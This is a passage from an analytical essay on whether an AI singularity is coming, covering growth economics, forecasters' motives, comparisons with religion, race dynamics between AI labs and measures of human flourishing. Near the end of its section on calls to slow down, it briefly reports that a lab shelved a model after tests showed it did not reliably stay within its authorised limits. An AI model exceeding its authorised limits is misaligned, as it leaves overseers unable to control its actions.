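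Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* continues the exercise with twelve indicators. It keeps three of Nordhaus's tests and drops the rest, partly because some are hard to measure. A more serious problem with the ratio of capital to output is that it could fall as a singularity approached, because self-multiplying machines might eventually produce more output per unit of capital. Nordhaus's negative result on that test is therefore weak evidence against a singularity.

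On 1 July 2026 the lab rated six indicators as neutral, four as mild evidence of a transformation and two as strong evidence. The neutral indicators included growth in output and productivity, and the two strong ones were capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. But the lab compares each indicator with its level around 2010, so one that has risen steadily since then can count as strong evidence even if its rise has not sped up. The lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

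### How slow tasks hold back fast ones

The economist William Baumol explained in the 1960s why rapid progress in some industries may do little for the whole economy. Playing a string quartet takes four musicians as long as it did two centuries ago, while a factory worker now produces many times more. Orchestras still have to pay musicians enough to keep them from taking other jobs, so concerts become expensive compared with factory goods. If people continue to want both, they spend a growing share of their money on things that are hard to produce more efficiently, and the economy's growth slows towards the pace of the industries that make them.

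Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). They showed that an economy can automate nearly all its tasks and still grow at a limited rate, because the remaining tasks are essential and hard to improve. Automating a fixed set of tasks raises growth only temporarily, so companies have to keep automating more tasks to keep growth high.

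The size of that temporary boost matters, though. Suppose every product needs a fixed mix of tasks, AI does some of them instantly and for free, and all workers move to the rest. If AI takes over half the work, twice as many people do the other half, and output doubles. The table shows the limit on output for larger shares, and the growth rate if the change takes twenty years.

| Share of work that AI takes over | Maximum rise in output | Average growth over 20 years |
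|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 3.5% a year |
| 90% | 10 times | 12% a year |
| 99% | 100 times | 26% a year |

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that checking AI's work is the last bottleneck, and that even 1 per cent of essential human oversight would prevent a singularity. That is correct if a singularity means growth that accelerates without limit. But the limit would matter little to most people if output rose a hundredfold in twenty years, a rise that would take more than 230 years at 2 per cent a year.

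The objection is strongest if the bottleneck is large, and physical work may be a large one. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) assumes that some essential tasks require physical skill. Folding laundry has long been harder for machines than playing chess, so AI could become superb at office work while building, nursing and repairs improved slowly. If essential physical work made up half of all work, output could only double, according to the table.

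### The case for explosive growth

Other economists ask what would happen if no such bottleneck remained. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) defines explosive growth as the world economy growing by more than 30 per cent a year. At 30 per cent, output would double about every 2.6 years. Like Scott Alexander, he thinks AI could restart the feedback between population and ideas that ended when richer families had fewer children. If AI can do everything workers do, the economy can spend its output on more AI workers, which produce more ideas.

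*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) models how AI could make economic growth accelerate. If a country doubles all its machines and AI workers, it can copy every factory and double its output without any new ideas. Research effort doubles too. The return to research effort, *r*, is only about 0.32 for the American economy, so doubling the effort eventually raises productivity by about a quarter. Together, these effects make output about 2.5 times as large. Because output rises by more than the inputs did, there is more to invest next time, and growth accelerates.

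An *r* of 0.32 is far below the value of 1 that AI software needs to accelerate by itself. The whole economy can accelerate at a lower *r* because AI workers also build factories, power stations and computers. Shortages of land or minerals would weaken this effect, but growth would still accelerate if doubling the machines and AI workers, without new ideas, raised output by more than about 60 per cent.

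Erdil and Besiroglu also calculate what would happen with no new technology. If an AI worker needs 10¹⁵ operations a second, an estimate for the human brain, its hardware cost about $15,000 in 2023. In their model, growth then exceeds 30 per cent a year if the economy invests about a fifth of its output, which many countries already do. But Kurzweil's estimate for the brain was twenty times as high. That would raise the cost to $300,000, and at 2023 prices no rate of investment would then bring growth to 30 per cent. The calculation also assumes that AI software is as efficient as the brain.

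Growth of 30 per cent a year would be unlike anything on record, which is an obvious objection to predicting it. Even China averaged about 9.5 per cent between 1979 and 2018. Davidson replies that people who reasoned this way in the past would have been wrong. By his figures, world growth first passed 0.03 per cent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 per cent around 1400 and 3 per cent shortly after 1900. The oldest figures are very uncertain, but growth clearly rose far above its earlier range.

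Davidson takes bottlenecks more seriously. Governments might restrict AI, experiments and mining take time, and people may want a human carer even if a machine is as good. He gives less than even odds that any of these would keep growth below 30 per cent, but admits he spent little time on the question. He also accepts Nordhaus's tests as a reason to doubt explosive growth within about twenty years.

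He puts the overall probability at more than 10 per cent this century, whereas Erdil and Besiroglu put it at about 50 per cent. Economists in a survey Davidson cites expected output per person to grow by an average of 2.1 per cent a year until 2100, though nobody had asked them to consider advanced AI. All these numbers are judgements that can draw on the models but can't be calculated from them alone.

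Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth in a wide range of models. Work from 2026 by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, summarised in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, finds that automation makes growth explode only if it removes every weak link. The two camps' findings are compatible, because full automation leaves no weak links. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) also describes a model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. The camps disagree mainly about how soon AI could do all essential work, including physical work, which growth theory can't answer.

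### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that even very capable AI would change the economy over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate the invention of AI methods from the development of useful products, the adoption of those products, and the changes in work and institutions needed to benefit from them. A laboratory can produce a better model in months, but a hospital may need years to test a product based on it, retrain its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant.

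Electricity is their main example. Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, but American factories saw little gain in productivity for nearly 40 years. A steam engine drove all of a factory's machines through long shafts and belts, so the machines had to stand where the shafts ran. Owners who replaced the engine with one big electric motor kept the shafts and gained little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and arranged the building around the flow of work. That required new factories, new skills and much trial and error. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David found that electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of factories' mechanical power in 1899 and only about half of it 20 years later.

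AI could spread faster, because people already have the computers and connections it needs. Nordhaus gives a deeper reason to doubt the comparison: electricity multiplied human work, but AI might replace it. He writes that going from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, whereas going from one to none makes it infinite. A company might also need to reorganise less for an AI system that could do a whole job, since it could give the system the tasks it now gives a new employee. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore most convincing for AI that still needs people to supervise it, as it does in most of its uses in 2026.

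### Adoption, output and jobs in 2026

The share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to Census Bureau figures discussed in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026). Large companies are adopting it faster. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this, although profits may not reflect benefits that competition passes on to customers.

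The bottleneck is clearest in software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads (reported by MIT Sloan, September 2026). Writing code became much faster, but deciding what to build, testing it and finding users did not.

The figures for the whole economy are less clear. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports the view of Erik Brynjolfsson, director of the Stanford lab, that American productivity growth doubled in 2025. He thinks productivity follows a J-curve, in which companies first look less productive because they spend time and money reorganising, and the gains come later. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* puts productivity growth in 2025 at about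 1.9 per cent, slightly below the long-run average. Brynjolfsson's own lab found no break in the labour productivity trend by July 2026.

Output figures can also mislead, because building a data centre adds to output whether or not anyone finds the AI it runs useful. The Economist cites an estimate by Jason Furman of Harvard that data centres and related investment produced about 90 per cent of American growth in the first half of 2025.

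In August 2026 Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no widespread job losses, but they did find that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. According to Ma, Stephen Brown of Capital Economics told clients that output in information and communication industries rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment fell. Brown attributes earlier job cuts to overhiring during the pandemic but thinks the continuing cuts are a sign that AI is raising productivity. If he is right, the productivity gains are so far concentrated in the industries closest to computing, much as Quiggin observed in 2005.

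## Whether believers in the singularity flatter themselves

The industries closest to computing have gained the most from AI so far, and they employ many of the people who expect it to transform the world. Critics find this suspicious. They accuse believers of timing the singularity to fall within their own lifetimes, of copying religion, and of giving their own generation and profession the decisive role in history. The accusation about lifetimes is the easiest to test, because researchers can compare each predicted date with the forecaster's year of birth.

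### Forecasts and the forecaster's own death

In the early 1990s Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that some of her colleagues, all of them men, expected to escape death by copying their minds into computers, which is usually called uploading. Kevin Kelly tells the story in *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007). For a 1993 talk, Maes found as many people as she could who had publicly predicted uploading, and compared each predicted date with the year the forecaster would turn 70. Her colleague Rodney Brooks wrote that the years matched in every case. Maes did not write up the talk or keep the data, so nobody can check how many people she counted or how close the matches were.

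Kelly turned the observation into a law, named after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. The law is that favourable predictions about future technology mostly fall within the forecaster's lifetime. His own collection of singularity forecasts gives it weak support. Even assuming everyone lives to 100, only half of the forecasts put the singularity before the forecaster's death. Kurzweil would be 97 in 2045. An American man his age lives, on average, into his late eighties, long enough to see 2029 but not 2045.

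Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested the pattern that Maes described, in which the predicted date falls near the end of the forecaster's life. They used 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which researchers at the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with superhuman AI, had collected. Of these, 95 implied a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong reduced each to a single year by taking the middle of any range. For 55 predictions, they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy. Only 12 of those 55 dates (22 per cent) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. *AI timeline predictions*, Armstrong's earlier report on the same collection, had found 6 out of 37 within that range.

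Coincidence would produce roughly this result. If forecasters spread their dates evenly over the next fifty years, and each could expect to die well inside that period, 20 per cent of the dates would fall within a ten-year window around the forecaster's expected death.

AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* applied a different test to a later version of the data, comparing forecasters' ages with their predictions. If people place AI just before their own deaths, a 70-year-old should expect it much sooner than a 30-year-old does. The correlation between a forecaster's age and the predicted number of years until AI was −0.017, practically zero.

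The first of these tests doesn't rule out Kelly's looser law, because a 45-year-old who predicts AI in 20 years expects it within her lifetime but well before the end. Armstrong and Sotala did find that predictors favor such dates. Of the 95 predictions, 34 put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years away, and the 15 forecasts that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Most people of working age who answer "in about twenty years" out of habit would predict AI within their lifetimes, whether or not they fear death.

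A common explanation is that such a date makes the forecaster's work seem relevant but can't embarrass him before he retires. That motive would still be selfish, though less dramatic than wanting to live forever. Selection could produce the same pattern, since people who expect AI soon are more likely to work on it and to publish a date.

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' forecasts looked just like everyone else's, but this was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to a misread spreadsheet column, which recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it. Armstrong and Sotala agreed. When Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by occupation, he found that 54 per cent of researchers working on general AI expected to see it in 10 to 25 years, compared with 27 per cent of other AI researchers and 13 per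 cent of people who were neither researchers nor futurists. These groups are small, and the researchers working on general AI could be better informed, more hopeful or both. The spreadsheet mistake does not affect the test about death.

The Maes-Garreau law may still hold for predictions about uploading. As AI Impacts points out, uploading is supposed to save people from dying, which human-level AI does not do by itself, so wishful thinking should be stronger in predictions about uploading. The data Maes collected, now lost, were about uploading.

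Kelly, who admits that he too hopes to live forever, also offers an explanation other than vanity. People find it hard to imagine the world after their own deaths, so the futures they can picture fall within their lifetimes. He listed several major changes that people then expected around 2040, about when his own generation would be dying. One was the peak of world population, which the United Nations now expects to come decades later.

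### How close the likeness to religion is

Kelly's comparison with the Rapture is one of many. The scholar of religion Robert Geraci has worked out the parallel in the most detail. Early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writers felt alienated in the present world, awaited a heavenly new one and expected to live there in purified bodies. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) finds the same pattern in popular science books about robots and AI. The table draws on that article and on *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010).

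| Question | Apocalyptic writers | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong with the world? | Evil makes good people suffer | Bodies limit what people can learn, and then they die |
| What will replace it? | God's kingdom, very soon | A world of intelligent machines, very soon |
| What will people become? | Angelic beings | Minds running on computers |
| What about the dead? | God will raise them | Computers will simulate them closely |
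| Why is it certain? | God has planned it | Evolution and technology lead there |

The likeness to religion is closest on immortality and the dead, and Kurzweil is fairly open about it. Geraci notes that Kurzweil called his work a "spiritual quest". Fisher and Severini report that he answered "Not yet" when a documentary maker asked him whether God exists.

The comparison with religious belief is weakest on why believers feel certain. Unlike progress in God's plan, Kurzweil's forecast of computing per dollar can be checked against the price of a graphics card, and it was wrong by a factor of more than a hundred. The singularity also has no last judgement. In the Book of Revelation God separates the righteous from the wicked, whereas Kurzweil's future is open to anyone who lives long enough to reach it, whatever their character.

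The parallel also fits some believers much better than others. Eternal life is not part of Good's argument or Chalmers's premises. *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (Farrell, 2025) cites Yudkowsky's hopes for perfect health and immortality, yet Yudkowsky is now best known for predicting that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. If his wishes had determined his forecast, he would be predicting a good outcome.

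Geraci worries that religious hopes could steer public debate and research money whether or not the forecasts are accurate. He does not claim that the parallel refutes them. He cites Japan as evidence that another attitude is possible. When Japanese factories installed their first robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals and workers brought flowers, because in Shinto both manufactured and natural objects can have a sacred quality. In this tradition, robots join the existing world and do not have to replace it. This is good evidence of how culture affects the way people welcome machines, but not of how capable the machines will become. Geraci is sceptical on that question, and writes in *Engineering Prophecies* that the leap from useful email software to godlike machines is greater than its champions really address.

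### Faith, cults and evidence

*Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (Bringsjord and Bringsjord, 2011) concludes that neither reasoning nor observation supports the singularity, so its believers are fideists, people who believe on faith alone. The paper adds that even religious thinkers such as Descartes and Leibniz considered fideism little more than wishful thinking.

The charge of faith is stronger than the charge of resemblance, but it depends entirely on there being no evidence for the singularity. The claim that there was none was already doubtful in 2011, since Chalmers had published his premises the year before. It is harder to defend now that economists estimate the returns to AI research and METR measures how fast models improve. Many people find this evidence weak, but someone who cites it and gives the singularity a 20 per cent chance is not relying on faith. The charge fits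 better when a believer is certain. Fisher and Severini quote Kurzweil as calling the singularity our "destiny", which implies a certainty that extrapolating a trend cannot justify.

Current Affairs' *The Singularity Prophets* sees faith in the cautious version too. It compares the argument to Pascal's wager, because sceptics are told that even a tiny chance of superintelligence destroying humanity should outweigh every other concern. The objection is sound when the chance is tiny, since anyone can invent a catastrophe and give it odds of one in a billion. But most people who worry about AI do not think the chance is tiny. In AI Impacts' survey of late 2023, the median researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) takes the more moderate view that a catastrophe this large deserves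 discussion even if it is very unlikely.

The science writer John Horgan debated Kurzweil at a conference in 2008 and treated the singularity as a harmless cult for people too smart to worship God. In *The Singularity Cult*, Horgan (2025) says it now scares him, because ChatGPT surprised him and because some of the world's richest men hold versions of the belief and have influence with the American president. He recommends *More Everything Forever*, in which Becker (2025), a science journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics, argues that Silicon Valley's dreams of escaping death and growing without limit serve the power of a few billionaires and do little to prepare anyone for the future.

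"Cult" is a poor description of people who have no common leader and disagree in public about whether AI will save or kill them. A few have tried to found a religion. The engineer Anthony Levandowski closed his church of AI in 2021 and announced its return in 2023 with "a couple thousand people", according to The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*. Horgan and Becker are more convincing when they write about power. Horgan quotes Altman as saying that climate change will not be particularly hard to address once we have a really powerful superintelligence. That promise gives people a reason to put up with pollution from data centres today, and it benefits Altman's company immediately, whether or not he keeps it.

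### What a likeness can prove

In 1931 Georges Lemaître, an astronomer and Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had begun in a single dense state. Some scientists distrusted the idea partly because it sounded like Genesis. In 1965 radio astronomers reported a faint glow across the whole sky, which the theory explained and its main rival did not. The theory did resemble scripture, but the resemblance was not evidence for or against it.

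A forecast's resemblance to religion can still help us find its mistakes. If religious hopes have shaped the forecast, it should contain claims that its evidence does not support. Kurzweil's data on computing give no reason to think that a simulation of a dead man would be that man, so this part of his forecast needs another argument. Such data do bear on whether machines will match people at programming, and that part would stand without the religious elements.

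The failure rate of similar predictions is also relevant, but it is hard to say which predictions are similar. People have predicted the end of the world many times and have always been wrong. One reader of *AI timeline predictions* said the best comparison they could think of for a forecast that stays decades away was the Second Coming. Another replied that people choose the comparison that gives the answer they already expect, and should widen their margins of error instead. Others mentioned nuclear fusion, which always seems decades away, and electricity and artificial fertiliser, which brought much of the abundance people hoped for.

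Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) compares fears about AI with earlier fears that technology would destroy civilisation. Those earlier fears became popular only after the First World War, when writers across the West expected new weapons to complete the destruction in the next war. They were right that weapons would become far more destructive and that air forces would bomb cities, but civilisation survived. The record is slightly misleading, because if a prediction of total destruction had come true, nobody would be left to write about it. Palladium also says that each prediction should be judged on its own reasoning.

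### The most important people in history

According to ABC News, Altman said "I've been waiting for this my whole life" on the podcast where he declared that the singularity had begun. He added that he and his colleagues used to talk about it at lunch in "a very not-serious way". The remark is likeable, but Altman is also placing the greatest event in history within his own career, at a company he runs.

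The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres think an ideology lies behind such claims. In a 2024 paper they grouped seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, singularitarianism and longtermism, under the acronym TESCREAL and traced them back to the eugenics of the early twentieth century. According to Fisher and Severini, Gebru and Torres believe that techno-optimism rests less on science than on a politics friendly to authoritarianism and a second wave of eugenics. The connection to eugenics has some support, since Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, as Current Affairs notes, discusses selecting embryos over several generations as one path to greater intelligence.

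A history of ideas can explain why rich people fund a project and whom they expect it to benefit, but it can't show that the project will fail. Gebru and Torres have a better argument, which doesn't depend on the history of AGI. They argue that engineers can't properly test a system meant to do everything, because they can't specify what it should and should not do.

In 2019 the philosopher William MacAskill raised a more general doubt about whether we live at the most influential time ever, when one person's effort can do most to change the long-run future. If humanity lasts a million years, about as long as a typical mammal species, it will live through 10,000 centuries, so the chance that ours is the most influential is 1 in 10,000 before we look at any evidence. Evidence that is 100 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is not would raise that chance only to about 1 per cent.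 To reach even odds, the evidence would have to be about 10,000 times as likely.

That is a demanding standard, but people often meet it. A lottery winner has good reason to believe she won, despite odds of millions to one, once she has checked the numbers on her ticket. MacAskill's argument shows how strong the evidence has to be, and a sense of living in exciting times falls far short of that.

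Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, replied in 2021 that our period is strange on any view. If the world economy kept growing at 2 per cent a year for another 8,200 years, it would become about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times as large, more than the number of atoms in the galaxy. Growth at the modern rate began about two centuries ago and so can't last more than a small part of a long human future. If the most influential century has to fall within that period of fast growth, the starting chance that it is ours is at least 1 in 84, rather than 1 in 10,000. Karnofsky also argued that the alternatives are just as odd. If our descendants spread through the galaxy, we live at the beginning of that history, and if they never do, something must stop a species that already builds rockets and computers.

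This is a good answer to the claim that nobody could live at a special time, but it doesn't show which of the 84 centuries is special, and the decisive century might not have fast growth. MacAskill has since become more open to the idea. In 2025 he and Fin Moorhouse argued that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years.

People are poor judges of how important their own time is, and they err in both directions. Henry Adams expected thought to reach its limit in 1921, and it didn't. But according to Palladium, only a few intellectuals in the 1770s realised how important technological progress would be, although the Industrial Revolution was beginning around them.

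Even if this century is decisive, engineers may not be the ones who determine its outcome. Population growth slowed because millions of couples chose smaller families, not because anyone built the control mechanism von Foerster proposed. Voters, courts and customers could influence AI as much as the people who build it.

### Doubt can be flattering too

Alan Turing noticed in 1950 that vanity can also make people doubt that machines could think. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* discusses an objection he called "heads in the sand", which holds that the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful, so we should hope they cannot. He wrote that we like to believe humans are "in some subtle way superior to the rest of creation". He expected this feeling to be strongest among intellectuals, since they value thinking most and base their belief in human superiority on it. He did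 not consider the objection worth refuting and suggested consolation instead.

Turing's own forecast was hardly flattering to people. Current Affairs quotes a 1951 lecture in which he expected machines to "outstrip our feeble powers" and eventually take control. People who believe that machines will soon surpass humans are not flattering their species, although the person who announces it may still enjoy being the first to know.

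Turing's point about intellectuals applies to some of today's critics. Writers, professors and programmers have a lot to lose if machines can do their work, and they gain standing by staying sober when others are enthusiastic. Fisher and Severini, who are sceptical of strong predictions themselves, say that universities often dismiss questions about the distant future of technology, especially when they seem to come from the technology industry. None of this makes the critics wrong. Turing's remark is also about motives, so it can't show that machines will think, any more than Maes's talk could show that nobody will ever upload a mind.

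### Inevitability and the calls to slow down

Belief in the singularity can also flatter people by excusing them. If someone is bound to build superintelligence, then a company that builds it first has done nothing worse than its rivals would have done, and it may tell itself that it will be more careful. Fisher and Severini reverse Vinge's point about competition. In their view, the belief that AGI is inevitable helps cause the race, and if AGI does become inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

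Suppose, for example, that a company counts the dangers of building a superintelligent system first as a loss of 4, a rival building it first as a loss of 10, and nobody building it as no loss. If the company holds back, its expected loss is 10 times the chance that the rival builds the system anyway, so it will hold back only if it thinks that chance is below 40 per cent. When two such companies each put the chance at 30 per cent, neither builds. If both then read a persuasive book and raise their estimates to 50 per cent, both build, and each was right to expect the other to build, though both would have preferred that nobody did.

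Something similar happened during the Second World War, when fear of a German atomic bomb drove the American programme. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had learned that Germany was nowhere near having one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but nearly all his colleagues stayed. Their work was historically important, as they had believed, even though they had been wrong about the race that justified it. But belief cannot make an impossible machine possible. Companies also compete for profit without believing in destiny, so Fisher and Severini's argument better explains why they are racing so fast than why they are racing at all.

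In September 2026 several of the competitors asked for a slower pace. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to accepting outside evaluators whatever other companies did. Altman agreed and promised to match that commitment, and Musk posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat.

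In the example, Amodei's proposals make sense for a company that would rather not race. Outside evaluators let each company see what the others are doing, which could bring the feared 50 per cent back below 40. The proposals also count against the simplest version of the charge that believers flatter themselves, since people who only wanted to see the singularity in their own lifetimes would not ask to delay it.

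Critics can reply that a man who warns that his product might be too powerful for the world is also advertising that it is very powerful and that the world should listen to him. In 2023, the investor Marc Andreessen accused some of the pessimists of a more commercial motive. Fisher and Severini report that he called them "self-interested opportunists", chief executives who would profit if regulation protected them from new competitors.

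People's sacrifices are better evidence of their sincerity than their writing. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that AI could kill everyone, and NDTV reported that he left before his shares in the company vested. According to Reuters, OpenAI shelved the October release of a new model after internal tests showed that it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. That was a sacrifice too, though OpenAI was already under pressure over the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's record is mixed. Semafor reported in February that the company had dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and METR later found that the company's rate of progress had nearly doubled. This doesn't prove that Amodei was insincere, because a company that fears its rivals would behave the same way, which is why he asked for an agreement.

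### When motive should lower trust

A believer's motives matter only to the extent that we have to take their word. We can check whether Chalmers's conclusion follows from his premises without trusting him. For predictions by people without special expertise, Armstrong and Sotala suggest asking whether the case would seem more or less convincing if it came from the Archbishop of Canterbury, Warren Buffett or the Unabomber. If it would, the reader is judging the speaker rather than the argument.

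When a claim rests on someone's word, how strongly that word supports it depends on how likely the person would be to say the same thing if it were false. Suppose we think there is a 20 per cent chance that a breakthrough is close. A disinterested expert would announce it nine times out of ten if it were close and one time in ten if it were not, so her announcement should raise our estimate to about 69 per cent. An executive who needs investors would be just as likely to announce it if it were close, but would also announce it six times out of ten if it were not. His announcement should raise our estimate only to about 27 per cent. He may still be sincere, because people are easily persuaded of what they want to be true.

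Kurzweil's record gives a rough idea of how large this effect can be. He rated his own forecasts for 2009 correct about twice as often as Armstrong's volunteers did, although different methods explain some of the gap. He was also judging events that had already happened, and there is much more room for generous judgement about events still to come.

Lack of feedback is a more basic problem for predicted dates than vanity. Armstrong and Sotala review research on expert judgement, which finds that experts do best on repeated tasks with quick feedback. A weather forecaster learns every day whether she was right. Someone who predicts when AGI will arrive has never seen it happen and may wait decades to learn the result, so even an expert with no vanity would have little chance to improve.

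Altman's statement that we are in the singularity is therefore very weak evidence, since he had good reasons to make it whether or not it was true. Anthropic's admission that AI had not yet produced a sustained doubling of its progress is stronger evidence, because a company that sells AI gains little by saying so.

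## Whether progress in computing brings human flourishing

Altman and Kurzweil expect cheap machine intelligence to make most people richer, healthier and happier. Researchers can test this prediction against records of health, life satisfaction and freedom, but not against chip counts or AI test scores.

### How cheap intelligence could improve lives

In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Altman forecast that programs that can think would read legal documents and give medical advice within five years, do assembly-line work within ten, and do almost everything in the decades after that. Labour makes up much of the cost of most things, so prices should fall if machines do the work. He asked readers to imagine housing, education, food and clothing halving in price every two years for decades, as computing did under Moore's law.

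Lifeboat Foundation's *Moore's Law for Everything* quotes Sam Altman's warning that "most people will end up worse off" unless public policy adapts, because power will shift from workers to owners of capital. He proposed taxing large companies and land and sharing the proceeds, which he thought could give every American adult about $13,500 a year by the early 2030s.

Kurzweil's *The Singularity is Nearer* has a chapter titled "Life Is Getting Exponentially Better", and in the introduction he credits the law of accelerating returns with exponential improvements in many measures of well-being. In *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, he describes a loop in which wealth pays for better schools and doctors, and healthier people create more wealth. AI would speed up every part at once. It would find better materials for solar cells, cheap energy would turn salt water into drinking water,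 and machines would print houses.

Prices in the United States have so far come nowhere near halving relative to wages every two years. According to Human Progress' *Time Pricing and Mark Perry's Latest Chart of the Century* (2025), consumer prices rose by 87.3 per cent between January 2000 and December 2024 while average hourly wages rose by 123.3 per cent, so an hour's work bought about 19 per cent more. If all prices had halved at that rate, an hour's work would have bought more than 5,000 times as much.

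The average also hides large differences. According to Fortune (2023), Marc Andreessen argues that technology makes televisions and software cheaper every year, while education, health care and housing get more expensive because regulation keeps innovation out of them. Regulation is one cause, but Baumol pointed out another, which is that teaching and nursing take a lot of human time. Housing also needs land, and robots can't make more of it in central London. Cheap intelligence would therefore help people most if it could teach and nurse, and least where people compete for something scarce.

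### Poverty, literacy and child deaths

Kurzweil's best evidence is impressive. AI for Good's *The future is better than you think* describes a talk in which he said that extreme poverty had fallen by about half in 20 years, and that only about 1 per cent of people guess this correctly when surveyed. In National Federation of the Blind's *How Exponential Technologies Will Impact Disabilities*, he argues that people are gloomy because, although the world is improving, news about its problems is improving faster. The table gives rounded estimates, and the oldest are very rough.

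| Measure, worldwide | Early 1800s | 1990 | Around 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in extreme poverty | three-quarters | two-fifths | one-tenth |
| Adults who can read | one-eighth | three-quarters | seven-eighths |
| Children who die before the age of five | 43% | 9.3% | 3.7% |

These are enormous gains, but they don't follow the computing trend. At the average pace since 1990, child mortality halves about every 25 years, whereas computing per dollar has doubled about every two and a half. The decline in child mortality has also slowed since 2015. The literacy rate can't grow exponentially for long, because it can't exceed 100 per cent.

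Most of the causes of the fall in child deaths and poverty had little to do with computers. Vaccines, clean water and mosquito nets prevented many child deaths, as did a mixture of sugar, salt and water that treats dehydration from diarrhoea. The largest fall in poverty happened in China after the government let farmers sell part of their harvest and opened the country to trade. But computing has helped in places. The economists Tavneet Suri and William Jack estimated in 2016 that a service for sending money by mobile phone had lifted about 2 per cent of Kenyan households out of extreme poverty.

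### Longer lives and slower gains

Health allows a clearer comparison, because its records predate the computer. The physician Peter Attia gives American life expectancy at birth as about 47 years in 1900, 66 for men and 71 for women by mid-century, and about 78 by 2000. Roughly two-thirds of the century's gain therefore came before 1950, when only a handful of computers existed.

Gains in life expectancy have slowed mainly because saving an old person adds fewer years to the average than saving a child. A baby who survives an infection may live another 80 years, while an 80-year-old who survives a heart attack may live another eight. Once few children die, further gains have to come from the old. The early gains show that health can improve quickly without computers, but computers could still help with further gains.

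S. Jay Olshansky, who studies ageing at the University of Illinois, predicted in 1990 that average life expectancy was unlikely to pass 85. In 2024 he and his colleagues checked this against death rates from 1990 to 2019 in Hong Kong, the United States and eight of the longest-lived countries. Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* reports that gains had slowed almost everywhere. South Korea and Hong Kong were the exceptions, probably because they made most of their progress late. Hong Kong's life expectancy is now about 85, so Olshansky's ceiling may prove slightly too low, but he was right about the slowdown.

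Olshansky and his colleagues define radical life extension as a gain of 0.3 years of life expectancy per calendar year, about the pace of the twentieth century. No country they studied is sustaining that pace. *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?* reports that they expect, on average, 5.1 per cent of girls and 1.8 per cent of boys born in 2019 to reach 100.

Kurzweil expects more than three times that pace within six years. He predicts longevity escape velocity, which the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey had discussed two decades earlier in *Escape Velocity* (2004). A person reaches it when medical progress adds at least a year to her remaining life expectancy for every year she lives. Kurzweil says people who look after their health already get back as much as four months for each year they live. In a lecture covered by *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (MIT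 SHASS, 2025), he said they would get back a full year by "roughly 2032". Jefferson Public Radio (2025) quotes him as adding that he doesn't guarantee immortality.

Even four months a year looks too high. An American aged 65 could expect to live another 17.6 years in 2000 and 19.6 in 2019, a gain of five or six weeks per year. That average includes people who smoke and never exercise, as Kurzweil could object. But the economist Raj Chetty and his colleagues found that even the richest 5 per cent of Americans, who are healthier than most, gained only two to three months a year from 2001 to 2014. Good habits help people live longer, but escape velocity requires continuing gains.

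According to Olshansky's figures, raising men's life expectancy from 82 to 83 takes a 9.5 per cent cut in death rates, and raising women's from 88 to 89 takes a 20.3 per cent cut. To add a year to life expectancy every year, doctors would have to repeat such cuts annually. At 9.5 per cent a year, death rates would halve every seven years. Age-adjusted death rates in America fell by about 1 per cent a year between 2000 and 2019.

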